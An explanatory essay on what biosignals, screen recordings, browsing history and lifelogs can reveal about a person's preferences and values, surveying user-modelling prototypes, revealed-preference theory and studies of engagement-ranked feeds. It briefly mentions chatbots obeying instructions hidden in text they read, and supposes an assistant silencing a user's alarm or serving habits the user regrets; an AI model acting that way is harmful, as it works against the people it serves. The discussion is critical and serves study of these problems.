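# What biosignals, browsing history and a lifetime of behavioural data can reveal about a person's preferences

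## The proposal to learn a person's preferences from their records

An AI assistant usually learns what its user wants from what the user types. Several researchers and writers have proposed drawing more widely on records of the user's everyday life, such as the pages they open, the messages they send and their heart rate. An AI system would use these records to build a model of what that person wants, then use the model to act for them, often before they ask for anything.

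*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Stanford University and Microsoft Research. The prototype passed screenshots of a user's computer to a large model that can read both images and text, and the model wrote short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. When a wedding invitation appeared on the screen, the model stated that a friend had invited the user, with a confidence of 1.0, and that the user needed to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. The system revised its statements as new screenshots came in. Gumbo, an assistant built on the system, searched these statements for useful things to do and, without being asked, found the first author a place to rent a suit within budget.

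In a separate test, 18 people let the system read their recent email. They judged about 76% of its statements about them accurate, including all of those it had rated with the highest confidence. They were judging whether the statements were true, and it is harder to determine whether an assistant that acts on true statements gives people what they want.

### What one hour of each record contains

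The proposals draw on biosignals (bodily measurements such as heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity), browsing and other computer use, and logs that run for years.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) studies computer use through 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, covering 1,837 hours of screen time over four weeks in 2021. A vision-language model converted the screenshots into descriptions of 359,219 actions, including banking, shopping, messaging and playing games. An average hour of screen time produced about 1,000 screenshots and just under 200 actions. The descriptions contain errors. In a test on desktop recordings without keyboard and mouse data, which the phone recordings also lacked, the labelling method's descriptions scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to descriptions written by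 people.

*screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* describes a denser recording, which captures one person's screen and webcam at four frames a second each, along with their timestamped inputs, and takes up roughly 1 GB an hour. It includes posts the person scrolled past, while a browsing history lists only the addresses of the pages they opened and when they opened them.

Biosignals alone don't show what a person was doing when they were recorded. *Is Biofeedback for Vertigo Effective in Ordinary Medical Centers?* reports a trial in northern Italy in which patients started with an average heart rate of 74 beats a minute, a muscle signal of 99.2 microvolts and a skin conductance of 2.1 microsiemens (a measure of how easily a weak current crosses the skin, which rises with sweating). To find out whether a patient was watching a film or arguing with a relative, an observer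 would have to match the readings to a log of what was going on at the time.

A log kept for years can contain the same kinds of things as a single hour of video or computer use. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) draws on a week of first-person video from one individual, which shows the person petting a cat and, later that night, driving. A record of many years would show the same cat and the same drive hundreds of times, along with the exceptions to these routines.

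*About Biofeedback*, a page from the Association for Applied Psychophysiology and Biofeedback, defines biofeedback as a process by which a person learns to change their own physiological activity to improve health and performance. The association and two other professional bodies agreed on that definition in 2007, according to the review *Biofeedback in Pediatric, Adolescent, and Young Adult Cancer Care*. *Using the Research Domain Criteria as a framework to integrate psychophysiological findings* describes a typical exercise, in which a client watches their heart rate and breathing on a screen and slows their breathing to between 4.5 and 7 breaths a minute. People sometimes call any use of bodily data "biofeedback", which confuses this kind of training with other uses of the data.

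In biofeedback, the person learns from the readings, whereas an AI system that uses the same readings to infer preferences does the learning itself, and the person may never see them. This matters because biofeedback is meant to change the signal. At a three-month follow-up, the Italian patients' average heart rate had fallen to 68.6 beats per minute and their muscle signal to 26.8 microvolts. A before-and-after comparison within one group cannot show how much of the change was due to the training. Still, it would be a mistake for a model to treat the lower readings as a change in what the patients liked.

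### Predicting a person and serving a person

A behavioural log is a time-stamped record of what a person did. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues' work on next actions, somebody snoozes an alarm at 07:00, 07:01 and 07:02, and those three entries make up a very short log. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in every situation, written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. This sleeper's policy would cover workdays, Sundays, mornings after a late night and future mornings, and the log is only a small sample of what that policy produces.

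A reward function gives outcomes numerical scores that represent what the agent wants. Suppose each extra minute in bed scores 1 and missing the bus scores −100. Someone who maximises their total score will snooze until the last minute from which they can still catch the bus, and then get up. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse process of looking for a reward function under which observed behaviour would make sense. From a year of mornings in which the person snoozes several times and never misses the bus, it might recover scores similar to those in this example.

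A model needs only a good approximation of the policy to predict a person. LongNAP, the model that Shaikh and colleagues trained on the phone data, takes a user's last 16 actions, looks up its earlier notes, and predicts the next eight. Training rewards forecasts that resemble what the user did next, including a correct forecast that the user will put off work again. On later data from the same users, 17.1% of its forecasts met the team's threshold for a mostly correct sequence. The team also released a simple assistant, SleepWalk, which passes the forecasts to a second program that carries out the predicted actions on the computer.

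A system that acts on its predictions of what a person will do can work against what they want. If it correctly predicted that a sleeper would snooze their 07:00 alarm, it would silence the alarm for them, even if they had set it to go running. Shaikh and colleagues raise the same worry about a habitual procrastinator, who may not want a model that helps them procrastinate, and they leave the remedy to future work. Inferring a reward function does not by itself solve the problem, because snoozing is consistent both with preferring sleep to running and with preferring to run but failing to get up.

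### Who has proposed it, and why

Plans to record a whole life go back at least to 1945, when Vannevar Bush proposed the "Memex", a desk that would store and index its owner's documents. By the 2000s, Gordon Bell of Microsoft and other enthusiasts for "total capture" wanted to add photographs, phone calls, locations and heart rate. They hoped mainly to help people remember, but few people outside research laboratories adopted the systems.

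More recent proposals give the archive to a model. In *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, a writer who posts as dev errata suggests that 1,000 volunteers wear body-mounted cameras and film their days, 14 hours a day for five years. Each would produce 25,550 hours of footage, and the group would produce about 2,900 years. *EgoLife*, a research project, collected 300 hours from six people who lived together for a week wearing camera glasses.

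The cost table budgets $300 per person for recording equipment, $770 per person for storage (3 GB an hour, at an August 2024 price of $10 a terabyte) and $300,000 for five years of recruitment and management. The total is $1,373,000, which is better read as the price of the cameras and disks than of the whole project. The table includes no payment for the volunteers, and $60,000 a year for recruitment and management is not much to keep a thousand people filming and deal with the bystanders they record. It also leaves out the cost of training a model on the data.

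The text already on the web is no substitute for film, dev errata argues, because writers edit it and leave out the inner dialogue and lifetime of experience behind it. Many different mental processes could therefore have produced the same page. dev errata expects first-person video to constrain a model far more tightly, so that a model that predicts a volunteer's next action well would have to work much as the volunteer's mind does. Such a simulator would have values no worse than those of the person it copied and, at first, intelligence no greater than a human's.

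No experiment supports this expectation, and the essay concedes that video does not capture inner thought. A model fitted only to outward behaviour also has more ways to reach the right answer through a process unlike human thought than a model that must fit brain activity as well, so it could behave differently from a person in situations unlike any in the footage. One commenter objected that most video contains very little information and could be replaced by a text description.

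The same reasoning extends to brain data. dev errata remarks that five years of continuous brain scans could reveal far more than video, if people were willing to live inside a scanner. Brain data might also help with AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Someone who answers questions at a keyboard for half an hour produces a few pages of text, and a recording of their brain during that time might add a great deal of information. The recording might also let developers train a model to reach its answers the way a person does, whereas text alone only lets them train it to give the same answers.

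Developers could use such recordings to train a model to imitate part of a person's brain signal along with their words. They could also replace a yes-or-no verdict on the model's output with separate measures of amusement, disgust and boredom. Most people could not report their reactions on a dozen such scales at once. Developers could also use the recordings to rule out some of the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well.

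A developer cannot interpret a brain signal until somebody has matched it to a feeling, and the obvious way to do that is to compare recordings with what people report. The method then depends on the self-reports it was meant to improve on. Nobody has established that it would work better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. Devices that stay outside the skull also cannot pick out individual neurons.

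The essayist Gwern Branwen proposes the most ambitious version of the general idea. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025; revised into June 2026) suggests replacing the all-purpose chatbot with a digital twin, a model built to answer or act as one particular person would. The twin would emulate its user's personality, values and preferences, and the user would spend their time deciding what is worth doing.

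His motives are productivity and self-defence. Chatbots imitate him badly and have done little for his work, and he wants a hundredfold increase, from less than one good essay a month to between one and three a day. His great-aunt no longer trusts herself to handle her own phone calls because of scams, and he fears that AI-written deception will put him in her position within a few years. Chatbots can be deceived too, since they tend to follow instructions in whatever text they receive. He argues that a model that had taken on one user's identity would have no more reason than the user to email the user's passwords to a stranger.

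Gwern proposes that the model should amplify its user and not replace them, avoid steering them in any way that does not come from them, and help them develop their ideals. The third principle is in tension with the method, because a model that improves by predicting what its user would write next learns from the person as they have been so far, before they have become who they would like to be. Gwern doubts that passively recording ordinary days reveals much about deeper preferences, so he also wants the model to ask its user questions. He describes this as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human defines the reward function and the system can ask about it.

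The design centres on an append-only log, a file where the system records every command, question, answer and document in order and never deletes anything. Gwern was exploring a first prototype in summer 2026, with a starting corpus of about 1 GB of text from chat logs, essays and forum posts, including more than a million of his own chat messages. An hour of screen recording takes up the same space, so file size is a poor guide to how much a record holds about its owner. The essay proposes a design but reports no results from the prototype, and Gwern does not claim that the design would solve alignment in general.

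Some software of this kind already runs on people's own records. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built in 2025, observed the screens of five people for five days, and two of them asked to keep it afterwards. LongNAP has a demonstration version that trains continuously on what its user does at the computer. Gwern, who advocates a rival design, writes that personalization in commercial chatbots typically amounts to a few stored facts, such as the city where the user lives.

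All these schemes assume that a person's records carry information about what the person wants. How far that is true depends on what a click, a faster pulse or a snoozed alarm is evidence of, and on whether a recurring pattern in the records explains why the person behaves that way.

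## Choices, enjoyment, preferences and values

Nora, an invented person, opens a video app in bed at 11 p.m. and scrolls through short clips until 2 a.m. In the morning she regrets it. She says sleep and her friends matter more than the videos, and this month she has cancelled two breakfasts with friends because she was too tired to get up. Her phone holds a complete log of the night. An assistant that learns from the log could aim at five different things, which call for different actions when she picks up the phone the next evening.

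Nora's choices are what she takes from the options open to her. Going by her choices, the assistant should queue another clip. Her enjoyment is how the experience feels while it lasts. She laughed a lot before midnight and felt almost nothing after one o'clock, so an assistant aiming at enjoyment would show her the funny clips and then stop.

Nora's stated preference is what she says when asked, such as "I want to be asleep by midnight". Her endorsed preference is the one she would stand by after informed reflection, and it may differ. For example, she might decide that half an hour of videos is a good way to end the day, and that she only said midnight because it sounded responsible.

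A value is something a person considers important, and it guides and justifies many of their particular preferences. Nora wants to be up for breakfast because she values friendship. For the same reason, she would stay on the phone until 2 a.m. with a friend whose marriage had just ended. An assistant that enforced her bedtime that night would follow her stated preference but work against the value behind it.

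*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between preferences and values. It treats values as guiding principles that hold across situations and compete for priority, and preferences as rankings of particular options. In its example, a teacher who has always refused extensions leaves an assistant in charge of the mail. A student asks for more time after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses, citing the teacher's rules, though the teacher would have agreed. The assistant knew every precedent but not the values behind them, which in this case put care for the student above consistency.

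### What a choice reveals

Economists start from choices because anyone can observe them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices alone, with no claims about shoppers' satisfaction. His main requirement, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is consistency. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she must not buy B on another day when she could afford A. If her choices satisfy a somewhat stronger version of this rule, an economist can give every basket a number, called its utility, so that she always appears to choose the basket with the highest utility within her budget. The ranking of baskets by utility is her revealed preference.

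Researchers who fit such models to real behaviour usually allow for mistakes. The most common version, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, makes the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. Suppose the next clip scores 1 for Nora, sleep scores 0 and β is 2 (invented figures). She will then carry on scrolling about 88% of the time. For any positive β, she is more likely to choose the option with more utility, so the model implies that she prefers whatever she does most often in a given situation. It can treat one late night as an error, but it can't represent a person who makes the same mistake on most nights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that humans do make systematic errors: people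 react to the wording of a choice, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen argued against taking choices at face value, because people act from motives other than their own advantage. One is sympathy, where another person's distress makes you feel worse and so you help. Another is commitment, where you do what you think is right even though it leaves you worse off. With habit included, there are at least four possible explanations for Nora's log. She may have watched for fun. She may have pictured her brother, who had sent her forty clips from a hospital bed, waiting for a reply. She may have promised a colleague to review the videos by morning and hated doing it. Or she may scroll out of habit whenever she lies down. Her taps could be identical in all four cases, but she would welcome more of the same from an assistant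 only if she had watched for fun.

Daniel Hausman objects, most fully in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a person's preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Romeo poisons himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice does not reveal that he prefers death to a life with Juliet, even though that life was available. Similarly, Nora may have kept scrolling because she thought it was about midnight, or because she had misread her calendar and believed she had the morning off.

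Johanna Thoma defends the theory in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She grants that the theorist needs to know some of a person's beliefs, but only to identify the options the person was choosing between. As Romeo saw them, his options were death and life without Juliet, and his choice reveals which he preferred. Once the theorist has described the options correctly, "preference" can still mean a pattern in choices, with no further theory of the mind. That is often all an economist needs. When the price of coffee rises, shoppers buy less of it for dozens of reasons, and an economist can forecast sales without sorting them out.

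Choices are also useful evidence because they involve giving something up. Nora can say that sleep matters without sacrificing anything, and saying it makes her look sensible. Spending three hours of her night on something else means losing sleep, so a friend who has often heard her say that sleep matters may reasonably give those three hours some weight.

Thoma's reply works well for describing and predicting choices, but an assistant also has to decide which of Nora's choices to help along. That decision depends heavily on whether a choice is a treat, a duty or a habit, and a theory that deliberately leaves out motives cannot distinguish between them.

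### Wanting, liking and wanting to want

Even when Nora's beliefs and motives are known, she may have been doing what she wanted while wishing she wanted something else. Harry Frankfurt described this situation in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as another clip. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish to want the clips less. Frankfurt compared two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want the craving to determine what he does, while the willing addict is content with it. Both take the drug, so a log of their behaviour would look the same.

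Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and being second-order gives it no special authority. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that the second-order desire is the real one and serve it. Nora's wish to stop might come from an article that shamed her about her phone. This is why the definition of an endorsed preference requires informed reflection. Her wish has to survive her finding out, say, that she sleeps equally well after half an hour of videos.

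Neuroscience also distinguishes wanting something from liking it, which Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated in rats. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Rats with extra dopamine activity worked harder for sugar but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. Applying this to phones is an extrapolation, but if something similar happens there, Nora's last hour is what strong wanting and weak liking would look like. Each swipe would be good evidence that she wanted to keep watching but poor evidence that she was enjoying herself.

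### When more time means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled this kind of inner conflict mathematically. They begin with a guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. They assume that the platform's operators want only to benefit users, so the result does not depend on greed for advertising money.

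Two selves share the user. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other is reflective and looks ahead. The items, which might be Nora's clips, arrive one at a time:

- With probability *p*, a clip hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next clip automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
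- While the reflective self is still interested, each clip is worth *v* to it on average. Each also uses up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.
- After each clip the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to it.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) clips on average, and each one brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second phase the reflective self has finished but cannot leave until a clip fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) clips on average, and each costs *W*. Adding the phases gives

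expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app. The following figures are invented, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9.

| Chance that a clip hooks the impulsive self | Average clips per session | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
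| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| above about 0.83 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The operators see only the middle column. As the clips become more moreish, sessions lengthen steadily, which looks like success until the user abruptly gives up the app. Better clips can produce the same early trend, so nobody could tell from session length alone which had happened. If nothing hooks the impulsive self and the clips hold the reflective self's interest for 14 items instead of 10, the session also averages 14 clips, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1.

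Compelling content can also be good for the user in this model, because Kleinberg and colleagues consider the case where the clips that hook people are also better clips. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, with the other invented figures as before. The benefit then peaks at 6 when *p* is 0.5, so a moderately compelling feed serves the user better than one with no pull. Session length keeps rising well past that point, and operators who maximised time on the app would end up with sessions of about 18.6 clips, where the benefit has fallen to zero.

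These results rest on some strong assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a value judgment rather than a finding about users. They also assume that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows accurately what the visit will be worth. Nora, in bed, may open it as thoughtlessly as she flicks from clip to clip. Where this second assumption holds, however, it suggests that an observer reading her log can learn more about what she thinks of the app from her deleting it on a Sunday afternoon than from the three hours she spent on it on Saturday night.

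### The gap in measurements

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from a study of Twitter (now X), whose algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the team also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read both sets in shuffled order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel.

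Over all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. The selections differed more in content, as the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt angrier, by 0.27, and also happier, by 0.12.

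Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people stay on the site longer with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent trial that randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. People's behaviour therefore clearly favours the algorithm, but what they say about individual tweets favours it only slightly overall and favours the chronological feed on politics. The data do not support the popular claim that people dislike most of what an engagement algorithm shows them.

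Milli and colleagues also simulated feeds based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the twenty or so they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. Stated preferences have their own biases, which a person might not endorse on reflection either.

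The study has limits that affect how well it applies to Nora. It captured a single moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and it had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank. Participants also gave quick verdicts on one tweet at a time. Someone can look at a hundred tweets, want to see more like each one, and still not want to spend the evening reading a hundred tweets. Nora might well approve of every clip and still not want to spend her evening watching them.

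Smaller studies look at how people explain the gap. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable posts. Participants blamed the ranking algorithm, which they thought favoured engagement over the quality they wanted. To reduce flattering answers, the researchers asked them to assemble a feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose more reliable sources and considered their feeds more satisfying than one built for engagement. However, choosing for someone else is easier than choosing for yourself, and participants did not have to use the feeds they made. The researchers had also excluded the four people who showed no gap, so the interviews cannot establish how common it is.

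Field experiments have begun to test whether people behave differently when a product makes it easy to act on what they say they want. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a news app that let readers adjust how complex or opinionated an article was without changing the event it covered. Customisation brought what people read closer to what they said they wanted, and their satisfaction rose. Most users asked, and kept asking, for less opinion and more fact, although a significant fraction wanted news that matched their politics.

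*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted users to choose their news sources actively. The mix of outlets in their feeds moved closer to their stated preferences and became less partisan, and the reduction in slant lasted. Some of the original gap between feeds and stated preferences seems to have come from inertia, with users drifting into a set of sources and never having an easy opportunity to change it. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that people's behaviour shows what they really want and their stated wishes do not.

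Both trials changed what people could set or select. Ranking an ordinary feed by values goes further, and the first question is whether people can notice the difference. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which 141 participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers then re-ranked posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's four highest-scoring values, showed them two versions of the feed side by side and asked which contained more content reflecting that value. A person could answer correctly every time without preferring the re-ranked feed or benefiting from it.

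### Preferences as a target for AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that revealed preferences would be a poor target for an assistant even if it could infer Nora's perfectly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he compares six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages, since the data are available and an assistant could use them to react in real time without waiting for orders.

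Some of his objections are about evidence. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, as a formal proof shows. Choices also cover only the situations a person has been in, so they reveal little about what the person would want in an emergency, where an assistant's mistakes might matter most. For example, records of Nora's ordinary nights, however many there are, don't show what she would want done if she collapsed.

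Gabriel's other objections would hold even with perfect evidence of what people prefer. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a habit of heavily discounting the future. They have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than a luckier person would. If Nora had lost touch with her friends years ago, her log might show no sign that she wanted company, and an assistant that served her revealed preferences would help her stay alone.

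An assistant can avoid many errors by following the preferences a user would have if she were rational and informed. But it then has to correct the preferences it observes, and somebody must decide what counts as a correction. A well-informed person can still have harmful or empty aims. Gabriel mentions a person who devotes a lifetime to counting blades of grass, at the expense of health and relationships. Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational. Gabriel ends by favouring principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. These could leave a user considerable freedom to direct the assistant, within limits that protect others.

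Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the foundation. They describe a "preferentist" approach that makes four claims: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rationality means maximising expected utility, an AI system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences, and it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences. Against the first claim, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when a decision comes up, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Nora may have no rate at which she would trade an hour's sleep for an hour with a friend, but modelling her with a single reward function requires one.

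Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, just as people expect certain conduct of a doctor or a secretary. This suits Nora's case fairly well. A decent human assistant would neither hide her phone nor hand her the next clip, and might ask at breakfast whether she would like a reminder at half past eleven. The difficulty then is deciding what counts as "good", because people will disagree about how far an assistant may push. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to negotiate such standards. They present their paper as a broad research agenda whose individual arguments are necessarily brief.

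*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews how values are treated in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles. Some 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

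The way Smart and colleagues chose their sample makes this result more likely. They began with four influential papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, then gathered papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and favoured those with the most citations. The percentages therefore describe the literature that grew out of training language models on human ratings, and they do not cover the newest work. Pairs of readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined value at all. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 questions in their table average about 70%. The finding about preferences is therefore among the more reliable ones, and more reliable than the exact figure for missing definitions.

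Treating preferences as values is harmless when the two match, as they do for someone choosing between two drafts of a cover letter. Nora's preferences and values differ, and readers can't notice such a difference if a paper doesn't define values.

### Whether there are fixed values to find

All of this assumes that Nora has values and that the difficulty lies in reading them. A sceptic would say that "Nora values friendship" is a handy summary of some of her behaviour and talk, and that nothing in her head corresponds to it. She may have had no preference between tea and coffee until she was asked. She then imagines a cup of each, and her answer depends on which cups she imagines. A different wording would have led her to imagine different ones. On this view, an assistant that searches her records for her true values will return something, because a fitting procedure always does, but it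 will have made up much of what it reports.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two decision experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which roughly half the participants showed patterns of choice that standard models of rational preference cannot accommodate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves hold that people construct their preferences. What a person cares about also changes over the years, so even an accurate reading would go out of date.

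But even when Nora constructs a preference on the spot, she may build it from reasons and values that recur from one occasion to the next. An assistant can then learn those reasons and values, even where her answers vary. Values can also be useful without forming a complete ranking. There may be no fact about whether Nora's ideal bedtime is 11:40 or 12:15, but 2 a.m. may still clearly be too late before a working day. Almost everyone, in almost all circumstances, would rather not be injured or lose someone they love, and rewording the question is unlikely to change that.

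Gabriel gives a related answer to those who doubt that values exist as objective facts. He points out that, in practice, an AI system can only align with people's beliefs about value, and that those beliefs are useful to communities whether or not they reflect anything deeper. The sceptic is probably right about many of Nora's smaller preferences, and an assistant that reported a precise score for each of them would be claiming knowledge that even Nora doesn't have. It would do better to leave those preferences open and ask her when the choice comes up.

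## What browsing history reveals

Browsing history is the easiest of these records to obtain, because browsers keep one automatically. Suppose that one evening Nora's history lists a search for a marathon training plan, a running club's page, twenty minutes on a news site and a supermarket order. A researcher who wants to get from those entries to a claim such as "Nora values achievement" usually goes through these steps:

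1. Software records the raw events: an address, the time Nora opened it and perhaps how long it stayed open.
2. The researcher cleans the data, for example by deleting automatic page refreshes and leaving out people who hardly browsed.
3. A program condenses the rest into features, such as the number of visits to each site. In newer systems a language model writes a summary in words instead.
4. The researcher fits a model to the features of people who also filled in a questionnaire.
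5. The model produces a prediction for someone new, such as a 0.7 chance that Nora cares about achievement more than the typical person does.
6. The researcher compares the predictions with a yardstick, usually the new people's own questionnaires.

What browsing history can reveal about a person's preferences is limited by the measure researchers check a model's predictions against. If that measure is a questionnaire, even a perfect model only predicts how Nora would fill in the questionnaire.

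Studies of this kind mostly report one of two numbers. The first is the correlation (*r*), which measures how closely predicted and actual scores move together. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line), and is negative when one score falls as the other rises. If *r* is 0.4, people whose predicted scores are one standard deviation above the mean have questionnaire scores that average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in actual scores that the prediction accounts for, here 16%.

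AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits questions with two possible answers. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who has the attribute than to a random person who lacks it. In an invented example, three people who value achievement highly get scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three who don't get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives nine pairs. The model ranks seven of them correctly, so its AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

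An AUC of 0.6 is a weak result, since tossing a coin gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off sorts about 57 people in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by guessing.

### Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel made this kind of inference famous in 2013 with *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, which used the things, such as bands and brands, that Facebook users had "liked". *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) compares its own results with that study's, and gives the earlier AUC as 0.93 for gender, 0.85 for political orientation and 0.73 for smoking. For the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness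 and neuroticism), the correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.43, which means they account for between 8% and 18% of the differences between people in these traits.

Two years later Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that a computer working from Likes judged people's personalities more accurately than other people did. They also tried to predict values from Likes, but the scores were low and appear only in the paper's supplementary information.

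The Facebook results don't carry over directly to browsing, because a Like publicly expresses a person's taste, while browsing is mostly private and much of it is for routine tasks.

### A month of ordinary browsing

Kalimeri and colleagues tested what ordinary browsing could reveal. A marketing company recruited 7,633 American adults; 5,008 shared a month of desktop browsing, and 2,625 shared a month of phone browsing and app use. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only each site's domain name, the number of visits and the time spent, so Wikipedia articles about grief and football would both appear as wikipedia.org.

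Participants also filled in two standard questionnaires. One measures five moral foundations, which are concerns that people bring to moral judgments: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other measures the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, including tradition, achievement, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for people close to you). The researchers split every score at the median into "high" and "low".

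Their model was a random forest, which builds hundreds of small flowcharts and averages their predictions. A flowchart might split people by whether they visited a given news site more than twice, then by whether they use a Bible app. The researchers fitted the model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had tested it on everyone.

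Some demographic questions had five or six possible answers, which makes the answers harder to predict. The table therefore gives figures for two-way splits, which are comparable with the high-or-low splits for values.

| Attribute | Type | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | demographic | 0.90 |
| Age (under or over 49) | demographic | 0.86 |
| Income | demographic | 0.70 |
| Democrat or Republican | demographic | 0.70 |
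| Education | demographic | 0.63 |
| Purity | moral foundation | 0.67 |
| Authority | moral foundation | 0.66 |
| Fairness | moral foundation | 0.58 |
| Universalism | value | 0.62 |
| Tradition | value | 0.60 |
| Achievement | value | 0.59 |
| Benevolence | value | 0.56 |

The ten values all scored 0.62 or lower, while the demographic and health questions all scored 0.62 or higher. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because for most attributes they are the best of four results from different combinations of desktop, phone and app data. Nora's attachment to her friends would come under benevolence, the value that browsing predicted worst. Phone apps alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

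Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express their values only on particular occasions, which a month of browsing may not include. Unreliable questionnaires are a less likely reason for the poor predictions. Participants' answers to the achievement questions scored 0.86 out of 1 on a standard measure of consistency across questions, and their answers to the tradition questions scored only 0.60, yet the models predicted the two values about equally badly.

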